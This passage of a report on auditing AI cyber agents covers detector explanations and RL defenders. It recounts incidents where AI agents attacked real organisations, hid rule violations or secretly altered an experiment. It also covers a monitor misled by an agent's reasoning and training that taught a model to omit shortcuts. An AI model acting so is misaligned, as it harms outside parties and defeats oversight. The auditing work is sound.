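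An auditor can most easily go wrong when translating the log into steps. If the auditor had only ATT&CK labels, e2 and e4 would look the same. If the backward trace still contained the false route from the web server, the auditor might report that the agent had used both routes.

Suppose instead that the plan and the log match completely and every step is in scope. An unrecorded attack on D would not show up as an unmatched step. The auditor can reduce this risk by checking the log of the network device in front of D. A match also doesn't show that each step did only what its name suggests. "Use e3" could cover taking control of F and then reading every staff file on it, so the auditor needs to look at the commands behind at least some of the matching steps.

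A match also doesn't show why the agent followed the plan. The agent might have respected the scope, or it might have tried to reach D in its first minute on W, found the connection down and returned to the plan. If the software that translates the log discards failed commands, both runs match the plan perfectly. The auditor should therefore keep failed attempts as separate steps, with their targets.

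## Explaining alerts and automated defensive decisions

A defensive agent usually isolates F because of an alert, which often comes from a trained model. The model has learned from past examples to score logins, connections or emails, and nobody wrote the rule it applies. An auditor can find the score in a log but not the reason for it. Programs that rank alerts for analysts have the same problem, and so do defensive agents that learn by trial and error when to isolate or rebuild a machine. Several methods can explain such decisions afterwards, but two methods often give different reasons for the same alert.

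### Dividing a score between features

Suppose a detector on F scores each login from 0 to 1 and raises an alert above 0.5. Someone logs in at night from a machine the account has never used, and the detector scores this login 0.9.

| Night login | New machine | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.1 |
| Yes | No | 0.3 |
| No | Yes | 0.4 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.9 |

Feature attribution divides a score between the model's inputs, which are called features. The difficulty is that a feature's effect depends on what else is present. The night login adds 0.2 to the score of a login from a known machine, but 0.5 if the machine is new. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, averages a feature's effect over every order in which the features could be added:

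φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, the sum covers every group S of features that leaves out feature i, and v(S) is the score when only the features in S are present. The fraction with factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features there are two orders, each with a weight of ½:

- Night login: ½ × (0.3 − 0.1) + ½ × (0.9 − 0.4) = 0.35
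- New machine: ½ × (0.4 − 0.1) + ½ × (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.45

The contributions add up to 0.8, the difference between this login's score and an ordinary login's 0.1. An analyst can see from them that the detector relied slightly more on the machine than on the hour, so it makes sense to ask first whether the employee has a new laptop.

An analyst can't tell from the Shapley values how much the score would change without one of the features. If the login had come during the day, the score would have been lower by 0.5, not by the 0.35 attributed to the login's timing. The figures differ because 0.3 of the score arises only when both features are present, and the Shapley method splits that equally between them. The analyst can see this combined effect in the table of four scores, but not in the two contributions.

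The contributions also don't identify a cause. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) points out that attribution describes associations inside a model and can't by itself show that a feature matters in the world. For example, the detector may have learned to treat night logins as suspicious only because the intruders in its training data lived in a distant time zone. The contributions would be 0.35 and 0.45 whether the login was a real attack or the employee was just working late.

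The contributions also depend on the login chosen for comparison. If F belongs to a hospital ward where everyone works nights, the natural comparison is a night login from a known machine, which scores 0.3. The new machine then accounts for the whole difference of 0.6. An auditor therefore needs a record of the comparison login as well as the contributions.

Real detectors have many more features. One of the public datasets used in *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) has 83 features, which can form about 10²⁵ groups. SHAP, the most common software for this purpose, has a shortcut for models built from decision trees. For other models, it usually has to estimate the values from a sample of groups.

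### Surrogate models and counterfactuals

A local surrogate is a simple model that imitates a complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single decision. The best-known method, LIME, makes altered copies of the alert and has the detector score them. It then fits a simple formula to those scores, giving more weight to the copies that are closest to the original. If each changed feature halves a copy's weight, the best fit for the login is:

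score ≈ −0.03 + 0.40 × (night login) + 0.50 × (new machine)

With equal weights, the two coefficients would be 0.35 and 0.45, the same as the Shapley values, so the explanation depends partly on a weighting that the analyst probably never sees. The formula also scores the alert at 0.87 instead of 0.9 and gives an ordinary login a negative score, which the detector can't produce. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) stresses that users need to know how closely a surrogate matches the original model near the decision in question.

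A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would have reversed the decision. Either of two equally small changes would have prevented this alert. The login would have scored 0.3 from a known machine or 0.4 during the day, both too low for an alert. An auditor can check a counterfactual directly by running the same version of the detector on the altered login, which is an advantage over a list of contributions. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* describes counterfactuals as particularly suitable for analysts because they suggest what to investigate next.

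A counterfactual explanation shows what change would reverse the model's decision, but that change may not make the activity harmless. If an intruder logged in at night from the employee's own machine, the detector would let the login pass. An intruder could therefore use the explanation to avoid detection. *SoK* (2022), an older survey of explainable machine learning in security, counts adversaries among the users of explanations. Organisations should restrict access to these explanations, as they would to an attack graph.

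### Defenders that learn by trial and error

Reinforcement learning trains a defender in a simulated network by rewarding good outcomes and penalising bad ones. The result is a policy, which selects an action from what the defender has observed. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, know of no response policy learned this way in production use. The evidence on these policies comes almost entirely from simulators and small test networks. The most widely used simulations are the CAGE challenges, a series of public competitions. *Ask the Expert* (2026) describes the first two, in which a defender protects a network of 13 machines for 100 steps. The defender sees only alerts and session data, and at each step it chooses from 54 actions in the first challenge and 145 in the second.

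Feature attribution might show that an alert from F led such a defender to rebuild F. It wouldn't show what the defender stood to gain, because training rewards the outcome of a whole run. Many of these defenders estimate the value of taking action a in situation s as:

Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here, rₜ is the reward t steps later, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over all possible outcomes. Suppose a defender has the following estimates, with γ set to 1 for simplicity.

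| Action | This step | Next step | Step after that | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild F | −3 | 0 | −1 | −4 |
| Do nothing | 0 | −2 | −7 | −9 |

Rebuilding F is a mistake if only the current step counts, but the defender chooses it to avoid a much larger loss that it expects two steps later, perhaps when an intruder gets from F into D. Most defenders store only the total expected reward, so this reason is lost. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) changes the estimator to predict each of the next rewards separately. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) predicts the outcomes expected at each step, for the rejected actions as well as the chosen one.

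An auditor can check such predictions against the attack graph. If the owner had already closed the connection from F to D, the prediction that D would be lost through F was wrong, and so was the case for rebuilding. But the auditor can't compare the predictions in the row for doing nothing with what happened, because the defender acted.

Another approach is to ignore the policy's estimates and record what its actions do. *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* (Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) does this for two leading entries in the second CAGE challenge, recording the true state of every machine before and after each action. Both defenders usually removed an intruder within a step or two, but many of their actions achieved nothing. About 56% of the winning defender's actions were Removes, which expel an intruder who has only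 an ordinary user's access. Only 0.26% of its actions were Removes on a machine with such an intruder, so fewer than one Remove in 200 could have worked.

The two defenders also used Restore, which rebuilds a machine and carries a points penalty, when they didn't need to. In 65% to 70% of cases the intruder had only ordinary access, and Remove would have worked without a penalty. The competition score doesn't show this. Some of the unnecessary restores may have been sensible caution, however, because the defenders couldn't see the true state that the researchers used to judge them. On a real network nobody has a complete record of the true state, so an auditor would have to reconstruct it from system logs.

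The defender's own output can also be a poor record of its actions. Rice and colleagues found that the simulator in the fourth CAGE challenge silently discards any action sent to an agent that is still busy with its previous one, but still deducts a point if the discarded action is a Restore. An auditor who explained why the defender rebuilt F might therefore be explaining something that never happened. KEEP, one of the two main defenders that researchers use for comparison, checks whether its agents are busy. When the researchers turned this check off, KEEP's score dropped 100 points from about −191, nearly all of it from penalties for Restores sent to busy agents.

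Some faults are easier to see during training. Goel, Moore and colleagues (2025) argue in *Unveiling the Black Box* that SHAP and LIME ignore the order of events, so they track how a simulated attacker's estimates change as it learns. They found that replaying the most surprising experiences more often, a common training technique, can make learning worse in large networks even when the total score doesn't show it. They haven't yet tested their method with practitioners, and an auditor can use it only if the developer kept the training records.

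### Turning a policy into a decision tree

Researchers can also approximate a whole policy with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) uses a method called DAgger, which first fits a tree to recorded decisions of the original policy. It then runs the tree, records what the original policy would have done in each situation the tree reaches, and refits the tree with those decisions added to the data. Refitting is necessary because one wrong choice by the tree can lead to situations the original policy never encountered.

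The usual measure of success is fidelity:

fidelity = situations in which the tree and the policy choose the same action ÷ all situations tested

Fidelity can be misleading when the important actions are rare. If a defender isolates a machine in one situation out of 100, a decision tree that never isolates anything can still have a fidelity of 99%. An auditor should ask for a separate fidelity figure for each action that can do serious harm.

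A tree can also be too large to read. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), which isn't about network defence, produced trees with about 1,800 questions per agent when limited to 15 levels and about 4,200 when limited to 20. At 30 seconds per question, the smaller tree would take about 15 hours to read. Tracing one decision through it takes at most 15 questions, so a large tree may be good enough for investigating an incident but not for approving a policy in advance. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) cuts branches off such trees in stages, so a reader can see how the structure changes.

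A smaller model isn't necessarily easier to read. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models into Lightweight Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) trained a neural network with 64,910 parameters to imitate a language model with 8 billion, and tested it on simulated computer networks of 4 to 12 machines. The smaller model needs much less computing power, but nobody can work out its policy by reading its parameters.

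To find out how much protection a simplified policy gives up, researchers have to let it defend the network, since a single wrong choice may lose D. The comparison needs many runs because KEEP chooses partly at random. Rice and colleagues found that two identical copies of it could differ by up to 14.9 points on the same 100 simulated scenarios. If a tree scored ten points below KEEP in one comparison of that size, the gap could easily be due to chance.

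### Testing an explanation

A common way to test an explanation's faithfulness is to replace the alert's highest-ranked features with average values and check whether the score falls as the explanation implies. In the login example, removing the new machine lowers the score by 0.6 and removing the night login lowers it by 0.5, which matches the order of the Shapley values.

The altered inputs in this test may be impossible. For example, changing one feature at a time can produce a connection whose shortest packet is longer than its average packet. The detector's training data contained nothing like that, so its scores for such inputs mean little. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a method queries such inputs, two detectors that agree on all valid traffic can receive different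 explanations. Someone could exploit this to hide what a detector relies on, by building it to recognise the artificial inputs and treat them differently.

The researchers then compared standard LIME with a version that repairs its altered copies so that they obey a set of protocol rules. They tested both on four public datasets with three kinds of detector. In five of the 12 comparisons, the faithfulness score changed sign, so one version's explanations appeared to match the detector's behavior and the other's to contradict it. The new version also samples its copies differently, so the repairs may not account for the whole change.

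Rankings of the methods are no more dependable. For neural networks, El-Mahmoud and colleagues found standard SHAP the most faithful method, with an average correlation of 0.63. DeepLIFT, which compares a network's activity on the alert with its activity on a reference input, averaged 0.51. *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (2025) tested 2,000 alerts on a different kind of neural network and ranked DeepLIFT first, at 0.76. An auditor therefore has to run the faithfulness test on the detector in use.

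An explanation method is stable if it gives the same explanation for the same alert each time. Standard LIME listed identical top features on every run in six of the 12 settings. With the repaired copies, the average overlap between runs in those six settings fell to 0.575, where 1 means identical lists. If each list had five features, two runs would typically share three or four. The original stability therefore came partly from how LIME made its copies.

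Attackers can also change explanations. When researchers altered traffic to deceive a detector and then corrected it to follow protocol rules, explanations from the most stable method had an average similarity of about 0.45 to the originals, where 1 means the same pattern.

A stable explanation can still be wrong. *Extending XReason* (2025) uses logic to find a minimal set of features responsible for a decision. For the login, that set would contain both features. In the paper's tests, SHAP gave identical results on repeated runs, but its feature rankings had an average correlation of only 0.14 with those of the logical method. The figure for LIME was 0.18. The paper treats its own method as correct, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair, because SHAP measures average contributions rather than finding a minimal set. *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* (2025) reports a more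 practical problem with SHAP, which sometimes missed features that are important to how an attack works and that a logic-based method found.

Different explanation methods rarely agree on which features matter most. Across the detector-method combinations that El-Mahmoud and colleagues compared, the average rank correlation was between 0.26 and 0.31, depending on the dataset. Some of this disagreement reflects differences between the detectors. But on one dataset, SHAP and LIME had a correlation of −0.14 even though they explained the same neural network, so features that one ranked high tended to rank slightly lower in the other. Agreement between methods is also weak evidence that their explanations are correct, since two methods with a correlation above 0.9 used the same reference input.

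Some alerts may have no explanation that anyone can test. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) finds that the controls needed for such a test could be built for only some cases, and recommends that organisations report whose alerts go unexplained. This matters when an alert accuses an employee.

Computing time also limits the choice of explanation method. The repaired version of LIME took about 1.7 seconds per explanation, and the corresponding version of DeepLIFT took under 7 milliseconds. At those speeds, explaining 20,000 alerts a day would take more than nine hours of computing with LIME and about two minutes with DeepLIFT.

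### Experiments with analysts

An explanation can pass all of these tests and still not help anyone. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), Microsoft's evaluation of its own product, is the largest experiment with professionals. It had 167 security analysts sort 25 emails each into malicious and harmless. Of these, 52 had no AI, and another 56 saw the agent's verdict and a short justification for it. The remaining 59 didn't know that the agent had set the order of their emails. Each queue included one harmless email that the agent called malicious and one malicious email that it called harmless, with a justification made up to fit.

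| Agent's verdict | Analysts who agreed, having seen it | Analysts who agreed, without seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious, wrong | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless, correct | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, wrong | 46% | 17% |

The differences in the top two rows could be chance, but those in the bottom two are too large to be. Analysts kept checking emails that the agent labelled malicious, and spent 53% longer on malicious emails than the group without AI. They tended to accept the agent's "harmless" verdicts, and missed nearly three times as many of the dangerous emails. This looks like automation bias, although the analysts knew that 95% of the "harmless" verdicts were correct, so they had some reason to trust them.

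In normal use, the product closes the emails it judges harmless, and analysts never see them. Bono defends this by arguing that analysts would mostly agree with the agent anyway. With that setting, and on emails where the agent made no mistakes, analysts found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the group without AI. About 83% of the gain came from the shorter queue and 17% from the verdicts and justifications. But analysts who saw a wrong "harmless" verdict still caught the error 54% of the time, which they can't do if the email is closed before they see it. A sensible compromise is to send analysts a random sample of the closed emails without the verdict, because analysts who didn't see the verdict caught the error 83% of the time.

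The trial can't show what the justifications contributed, since no group saw the verdict without one. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) compared four kinds of explanation. Twelve analysts and twelve graduate students each judged four simulated alerts with every kind.

| Explanation | Correct | Seconds per alert | Workload (0–100) | Trust (0–100) |
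|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence level | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 | 54.2 |
| Short written reason | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 | 62.7 |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 | 71.4 |
| Confidence level, with a reason on request | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 | 77.9 |

Counterfactuals led to more correct decisions than written reasons, but took longer and were more tiring. The difference of four percentage points between the two best kinds of explanation could be due to chance. Participants read written reasons quickly, and novices sometimes accepted them uncritically. Nobody worked without an explanation, so the study can't show that any of the four kinds is better than none. The trust score comes from a questionnaire, and a high score is good only if the system is trustworthy.

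Showing people less information may help them more than explaining everything. Singh and colleagues had 13 people, only one of whom had used an intrusion detection system, classify 12 alerts each. Participants got 65.4% right and took 187 seconds per alert when they saw every feature, compared with 86.5% and 142 seconds when an assistant selected the relevant ones. Both versions included SHAP explanations, and trust was no higher in the second. Accuracy returned to 65.4% when participants could switch back to the full list, but they always did this version last and may have been tired.

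*Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) reports on a survey of 248 security staff and interviews with 24. People sorting alerts said they want to know what to do next and how an alert relates to others. Few mentioned using detailed feature scores under time pressure. Participants were also willing to accept less accurate output if the explanation seemed relevant and cited evidence. This should concern auditors, because a convincing explanation may be why nobody caught a mistake.

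*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022), an older experiment with the general public, found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation made the mistake easier to spot. The made-up justifications in Microsoft's trial made mistakes harder to spot, because the researchers had removed any obvious conflict with the email. An analyst is more likely to catch a false alarm if the explanation includes something they can check, such as the name of the supposedly new machine.

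### Readable models or explained ones

Some researchers would avoid the problem by using models that people can read. The table of four login scores is one such model. It is the complete rule, so it can't misrepresent the decision, and an auditor can disagree with it before anyone relies on it. An explanation of an opaque model is a second model that may itself be wrong, and the disagreement between SHAP and LIME shows that such errors are common.

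Opaque models don't always perform better, though that is the usual argument for them. *Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search* (Hammar, Dhir and Stadler, 2024) describes a defender that works from an explicit model of how actions and events in the second CAGE challenge affect each other, and searches through possible futures at each step. The defender matched the best learned defenders and needed roughly a hundredth of the computing time of its closest competitor. An auditor can inspect the model's assumptions, although the search is too long to read. But the model describes a simulator with fixed rules, and nobody has a comparable description of a real company's network.

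Intrusion detectors often have more inputs than they need. El-Mahmoud and colleagues used attributions to remove 85% of the inputs, then retrained the detectors. Scores typically fell by 0.68 percentage points on a combined measure of false alarms and misses. This measure gives common kinds of traffic the most weight, so it could hide a larger loss on a rare attack. The smaller detectors are still opaque, but an analyst has fewer inputs to consider.

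An opaque model may be the only kind that works for alerts that come from thousands of subtle patterns. In *Agentic AI for Cybersecurity*, Kojukhov and Bovshover (2026) propose allowing automated action only when there is an adequate explanation. When a login looks unusual, their system lists competing explanations, such as travel or a stolen password, then acts if it has enough information and otherwise asks a person. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further by including an explanation score in the defender's training. This is risky because a defender rewarded for its explanations may learn to score well without becoming easier to understand.

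Basing the condition on evidence is safer. The owner of the example network could let an opaque detector rank logins, but write a readable rule that isolates F only if the score is above 0.8 and the network device in front of D has logged a new kind of connection from F within the past ten minutes. An auditor can check both conditions from the logs without knowing why the detector gave the login 0.9. The detector can still miss an intruder, but a false alarm alone can no longer cut staff off from their files.

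## Whether an agent's own explanation can be believed

A login detector gives only a number, but an agent built on a language model also writes about what it is doing. Suppose the agent in the example network attacks D, and the auditor finds the sentence "D is a test copy, so it is in scope". How strong this sentence is as evidence depends on whether the agent wrote it before the attack, in its final report, or in reply to the auditor's question.

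| Text | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the action | Facts and options the agent considered before it knew the result | Whether they led to the action, or what the agent left unwritten |
| Summary written afterwards | What the agent told its owner, for comparison with the logs | What the agent was considering when it acted |
| Answer to an auditor's question | Details missing from both other texts | Whether the agent had that reason when it acted |

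An agent's accounts of its own actions can contradict each other. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes an agent that recognised a rule in its written reasoning and identified a way to comply with it. The agent broke the rule anyway and concealed this in its reply to the user, so an auditor who saw only the reply would have missed the violation. In a case on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered an experiment it objected to, let the run appear successful, and disclosed the change only when someone asked directly.

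Asking an agent about its actions can uncover what its summary omits. But the model produces its answer by processing the transcript again, so the answer may be a plausible reason worked out afterward rather than the actual reason for the action.

### Four exercises that reached real systems

The most detailed evidence on whether to believe an agent's explanation comes from four incidents in 2026, in which Claude models attacked real organisations during security exercises. Each model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. None of the instructions listed the systems in scope.

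| Model | What it did | How it described its targets |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, in four separate runs | A real company taking part in the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Simulated |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system after its own target shut down | Simulated, until it recognised a real company and stopped |
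| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outside system after trying to abandon an impossible task | Part of the exercise |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) covered the first three incidents. It treated them as closer to operational failures than to model failures, on the grounds that the models mostly believed their targets were simulated. The evidence for that belief was what the models had written. For example, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the software on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution", then concluded that the internet was simulated and published it.

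A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) raised the possibility of motivated reasoning. In September, Anthropic published a fuller assessment that withdrew the original inference and acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed. The assessment found that models had interpreted evidence selectively to justify their actions (biased reasoning) and kept pursuing tasks even when this could cause harm (recklessness). It found no sign that the models had goals beyond their tasks or tried to hide what they had done.

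If a false belief caused the attacks, correct instructions might prevent more of them, but an agent with biased reasoning may explain away the instructions too.

Anthropic was assessing its own models, though it published the Mythos 5 transcript and agreed to give METR access for an independent investigation. Its researchers used five methods. They found the fourth incident later and examined it in less depth.

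### Reading the reasoning and asking questions

The researchers first read each passage of reasoning beside the action that followed it. Mythos 5 described the results of its actions as part of a simulation 72% of the time, did not address whether they were real 27% of the time, and clearly called them real about 1% of the time. In five places it wrote that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated, although none of those steps was harmful in itself. It never systematically tested whether the environment was real.

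Reading in this way shows where the model's level of care doesn't match its stated belief, but it misses any considerations the model never wrote down.

The second method was to stop a transcript at a chosen point, insert a question from a person and collect the model's answers. Shortly after Mythos 5 chose its plan, it acknowledged in up to 88% of its answers that it might affect real systems. This share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the software, at around action 1,400. It later jumped to about 40% after a routine step that condenses the older part of a transcript into a summary. The answers therefore depended partly on which text was still in the model's context.

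Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers, up from 13%, when the researchers described the answer as a private note that operators would not read. When it admitted some chance of harm and they asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. At least one of two contradictory answers can't be an honest report of what the model believed.

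The wording of a question can also affect an agent's answer. Opus 4.7 answered 75% of the time that it had authority to access the real company's system. When the researchers then asked who had granted that authority and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that the authority did not extend that far. The second question hints at the expected answer, so an auditor can't tell whether the model was correcting itself or agreeing with the questioner. It is better to start with an open question and record the exact wording of every question with its answer.

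### Showing the evidence to a fresh copy

For the third method, the researchers gave separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool results from the incident one at a time, without the earlier transcript. The copies judged 79% of them to be evidence of a real system. The researchers ran the same test on the period when the internal research model was debating whether the internet was real. The figure was 66%, compared with 31% in the model's original reasoning. Both models could recognise the evidence, so something in the context had changed how they interpreted it.

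The comparison is not entirely fair. The researchers asked the copies a direct question, whereas the original model had to raise the question unprompted. The copies also hadn't read the instruction that there was no internet access, which gave the original model a legitimate reason to expect a simulation.

That instruction could justify discounting some evidence that the internet was real. Suppose it made a simulation 95% likely, and the model then received a tool result three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The odds that the internet was real would rise from 5:95 to 15:95, a probability of 14%, so the model could still reasonably conclude that it was in a simulation. After five such results, the odds would be 5 × 3⁵ : 95, a probability of 93%. This calculation assumes that each result is independent evidence, whereas a well-made simulation would look real every time.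 Even so, Mythos 5 received far more than five such results, and a model seriously considering whether the internet was real would at least have tested it.

### Changing the evidence and running the agent again

The fourth method tests a stated reason directly. The researchers cut the transcript just before an important action, edited the evidence and had the model continue from there many times. (Tests of explanations for alert detectors work on the same principle.) The effect of an edit is:

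effect = P(action | original evidence) − P(action | edited evidence)

Opus 4.7 had written that the company was real but belonged to the exercise. If that was why it acted against the company, more proof that the company was real should make no difference, while evidence that the attack was unauthorised should make the model stop. The table shows the share of reruns in which the model acted against the company.

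| Added to the transcript | Only read pages or data | Scanned, changed data or tried to bypass a login | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48% | 21% | 69% |
| Record showing an established business | 50% | 17% | 67% |
| Notice on the system that access is not permitted | 21% | 2% | 23% |
| Instruction from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The results fit the model's stated reason well, which suggests that its explanation was faithful. But the reasoning it described was careless, because the model almost never checked whether it had permission and questioned this in only 1.5% of reruns.

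Mythos 5's explanation fit its behavior less well. If it attacked only because it believed the internet was simulated, doubting the simulation should have made it hold back. At the point where it was about to commit to its plan, adding signs that the system was real raised the share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it took the harmful course in about 45% of reruns either way. Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the software by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of reruns.

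The model may have used the simulation as an excuse, or it may have cared about real harm but been willing to act unless it was nearly certain of causing it. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but under either one, suspecting that the target was real would not have been enough to stop the model.

Reruns of the internal research model also weakened the suggestion that more advanced models might behave better. Anthropic had cautiously suggested this in July because the model, the newest of the three, stopped by itself when it recognised a real company. When the researchers reran it from that moment, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It never stopped when they replaced the company's name with a fictional one, so evidence that the company was real did affect its behaviour, but the original outcome was partly luck.

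The researchers also inserted sentences into this model's reasoning. A sentence stating that the company was real made the model stop every time, and with one stating that the internet was simulated, it never stopped. A neutral sentence raised the rate of stopping from 5.5% to 14%. An auditor who uses this method therefore needs to test an edit unrelated to the stated reason as a control, to see how much editing alone changes the behaviour.

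Some influences on an agent's action may not appear in its reasoning. In reruns near its harmful actions, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time if it had just read a reminder of the scope, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three more turns since the reminder. Anthropic suspects that the model continued partly because it was already on that course, a reason the model never gave.

These experiments have limits. The earlier harmful actions stay in the transcript and may encourage more of them. In longer reruns, another Claude model simulated the tool results, and language models did most of the grading. A grader that is consistently too strict affects every condition, so the differences between conditions are more reliable than the percentages.

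Anthropic also built new simulated exercises whose only solutions were out of scope. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, and in every one of those runs it had described at least part of the situation as fake. That pattern alone doesn't show that the belief caused the harm, because a model making excuses would produce the same pattern. The model was also right that these exercises were simulated. Claude models do much of their training in simulated environments, which may make them too quick to assume a simulation when they are unsure.

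### Examining internal activations

The fifth method examines the model's activations (its internal numerical activity) instead of relying on the model's account of itself. One tool turns the activations into a written description, and another measures how closely they resemble the activations that usually come before a particular word.

In its text for 234 actions, Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated. For 44 of these actions (19%), the first tool's description indicated that the environment was real. The second tool found signals for words such as "probably" and "perhaps" slightly more often in sentences about a simulation (11.6% of positions) than in similar sentences (8.2%). The model may have had doubts that it did not write down.

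But the first tool's descriptions can include made-up details. Some of its descriptions of the model's answers mentioned "building a justification for continuing", which might only describe what was already visible in the text. Anthropic considers these results inconclusive. The owner of the example network usually couldn't reproduce them, because companies that host models seldom give customers access to activations.

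Anthropic's researchers trust written reasoning and follow-up answers most, since they have the most experience interpreting them. The reruns seem to be stronger evidence of whether a stated reason is genuine, because the other two depend on the agent's honesty, which is in question.

### A monitor that believed the reasoning

Automated reviewers can also accept a bad explanation. Anthropic tested a monitor, itself a Claude model, that checks transcripts afterwards for sabotage and reckless behaviour. It flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that the environment was simulated and nothing real was at risk. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left the instructions, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

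Removing the reasoning does not always work, however. The same monitor would have caught the internal research model only because its reasoning described the harm it had done. Without the reasoning, the monitor flagged nothing. It is safer to review each transcript once with the reasoning and once without, and to send a person anything that either review flags. This roughly doubles the computation and will produce more false alarms.

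### Training that teaches a model to leave things out

How a developer trains a model also affects how much its written reasoning discloses. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for shortcuts, or ways of earning a good score without doing the task as intended, accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. According to a passage from the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% during training. Signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26%, while words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in its reasoning.

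Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts early in training, 112 of them undisclosed. If the 26% increase applies to the number of shortcuts, it later took 1,260, of which 459 were undisclosed. Undisclosed shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, but an auditor who searched the reasoning for mentions of cheating would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half.

In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate, so the penalty probably caused the change. The run was small and not part of any production model. Anthropic found that it had also accidentally trained on written reasoning in some of its own runs. It tries to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month to overhaul them.

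An auditor should therefore ask the developer whether training put any pressure on the reasoning. The developer may not know the full answer. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this at its release because no test for it existed yet. Researchers at OpenAI warn that reasoning about oversight may not stay readable as training continues. New model designs could also leave auditors less reasoning to read. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use recurrent depth, a technique that lets it operate outside the usual step-by-step reasoning.

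### Keeping the reasoning and testing it

An auditor could respond to all this by ignoring the agent's written reasoning and judging only its actions. That is the right approach for some questions. The logs show whether the agent attacked D. The scope document shows whether the attack was authorised, and the agent's explanation can't change that. Bindschaedler and colleagues' record, which leaves reasoning out, fits this approach.

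Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 both attacked outsiders, and their actions alone would not have shown how they differed. Their reasoning suggested that one had misjudged what it had permission to do and the other had dismissed evidence about where it was. The researchers also used the reasoning to choose which evidence to edit. Without it, they would have had to guess among hundreds of possible causes. It makes sense to keep the reasoning and treat each stated reason as a hypothesis.

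Training tends to favour text that makes an agent look good, so an auditor should take incriminating statements seriously and require much more support for convenient excuses. For example, an agent might write that a target is out of scope and then attack it anyway. Admissions made in reply to a leading question are weaker evidence than unprompted ones, as the answers from Opus 4.7 show.

An auditor can use the following rule to corroborate a stated reason:

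1. Find the reason in text that the harness logged before the action. If it appears only in a later summary or answer, treat it as an account written afterwards.
2. Check the facts behind it against records the agent did not write, and check that the agent had actually seen evidence for them.
3. Change those facts in a copy of the transcript and rerun the agent many times on an isolated copy of the network. Do the same with an irrelevant change as a control.
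4. Accept the reason as a cause only if the action becomes much less common after the relevant change and not after the control.

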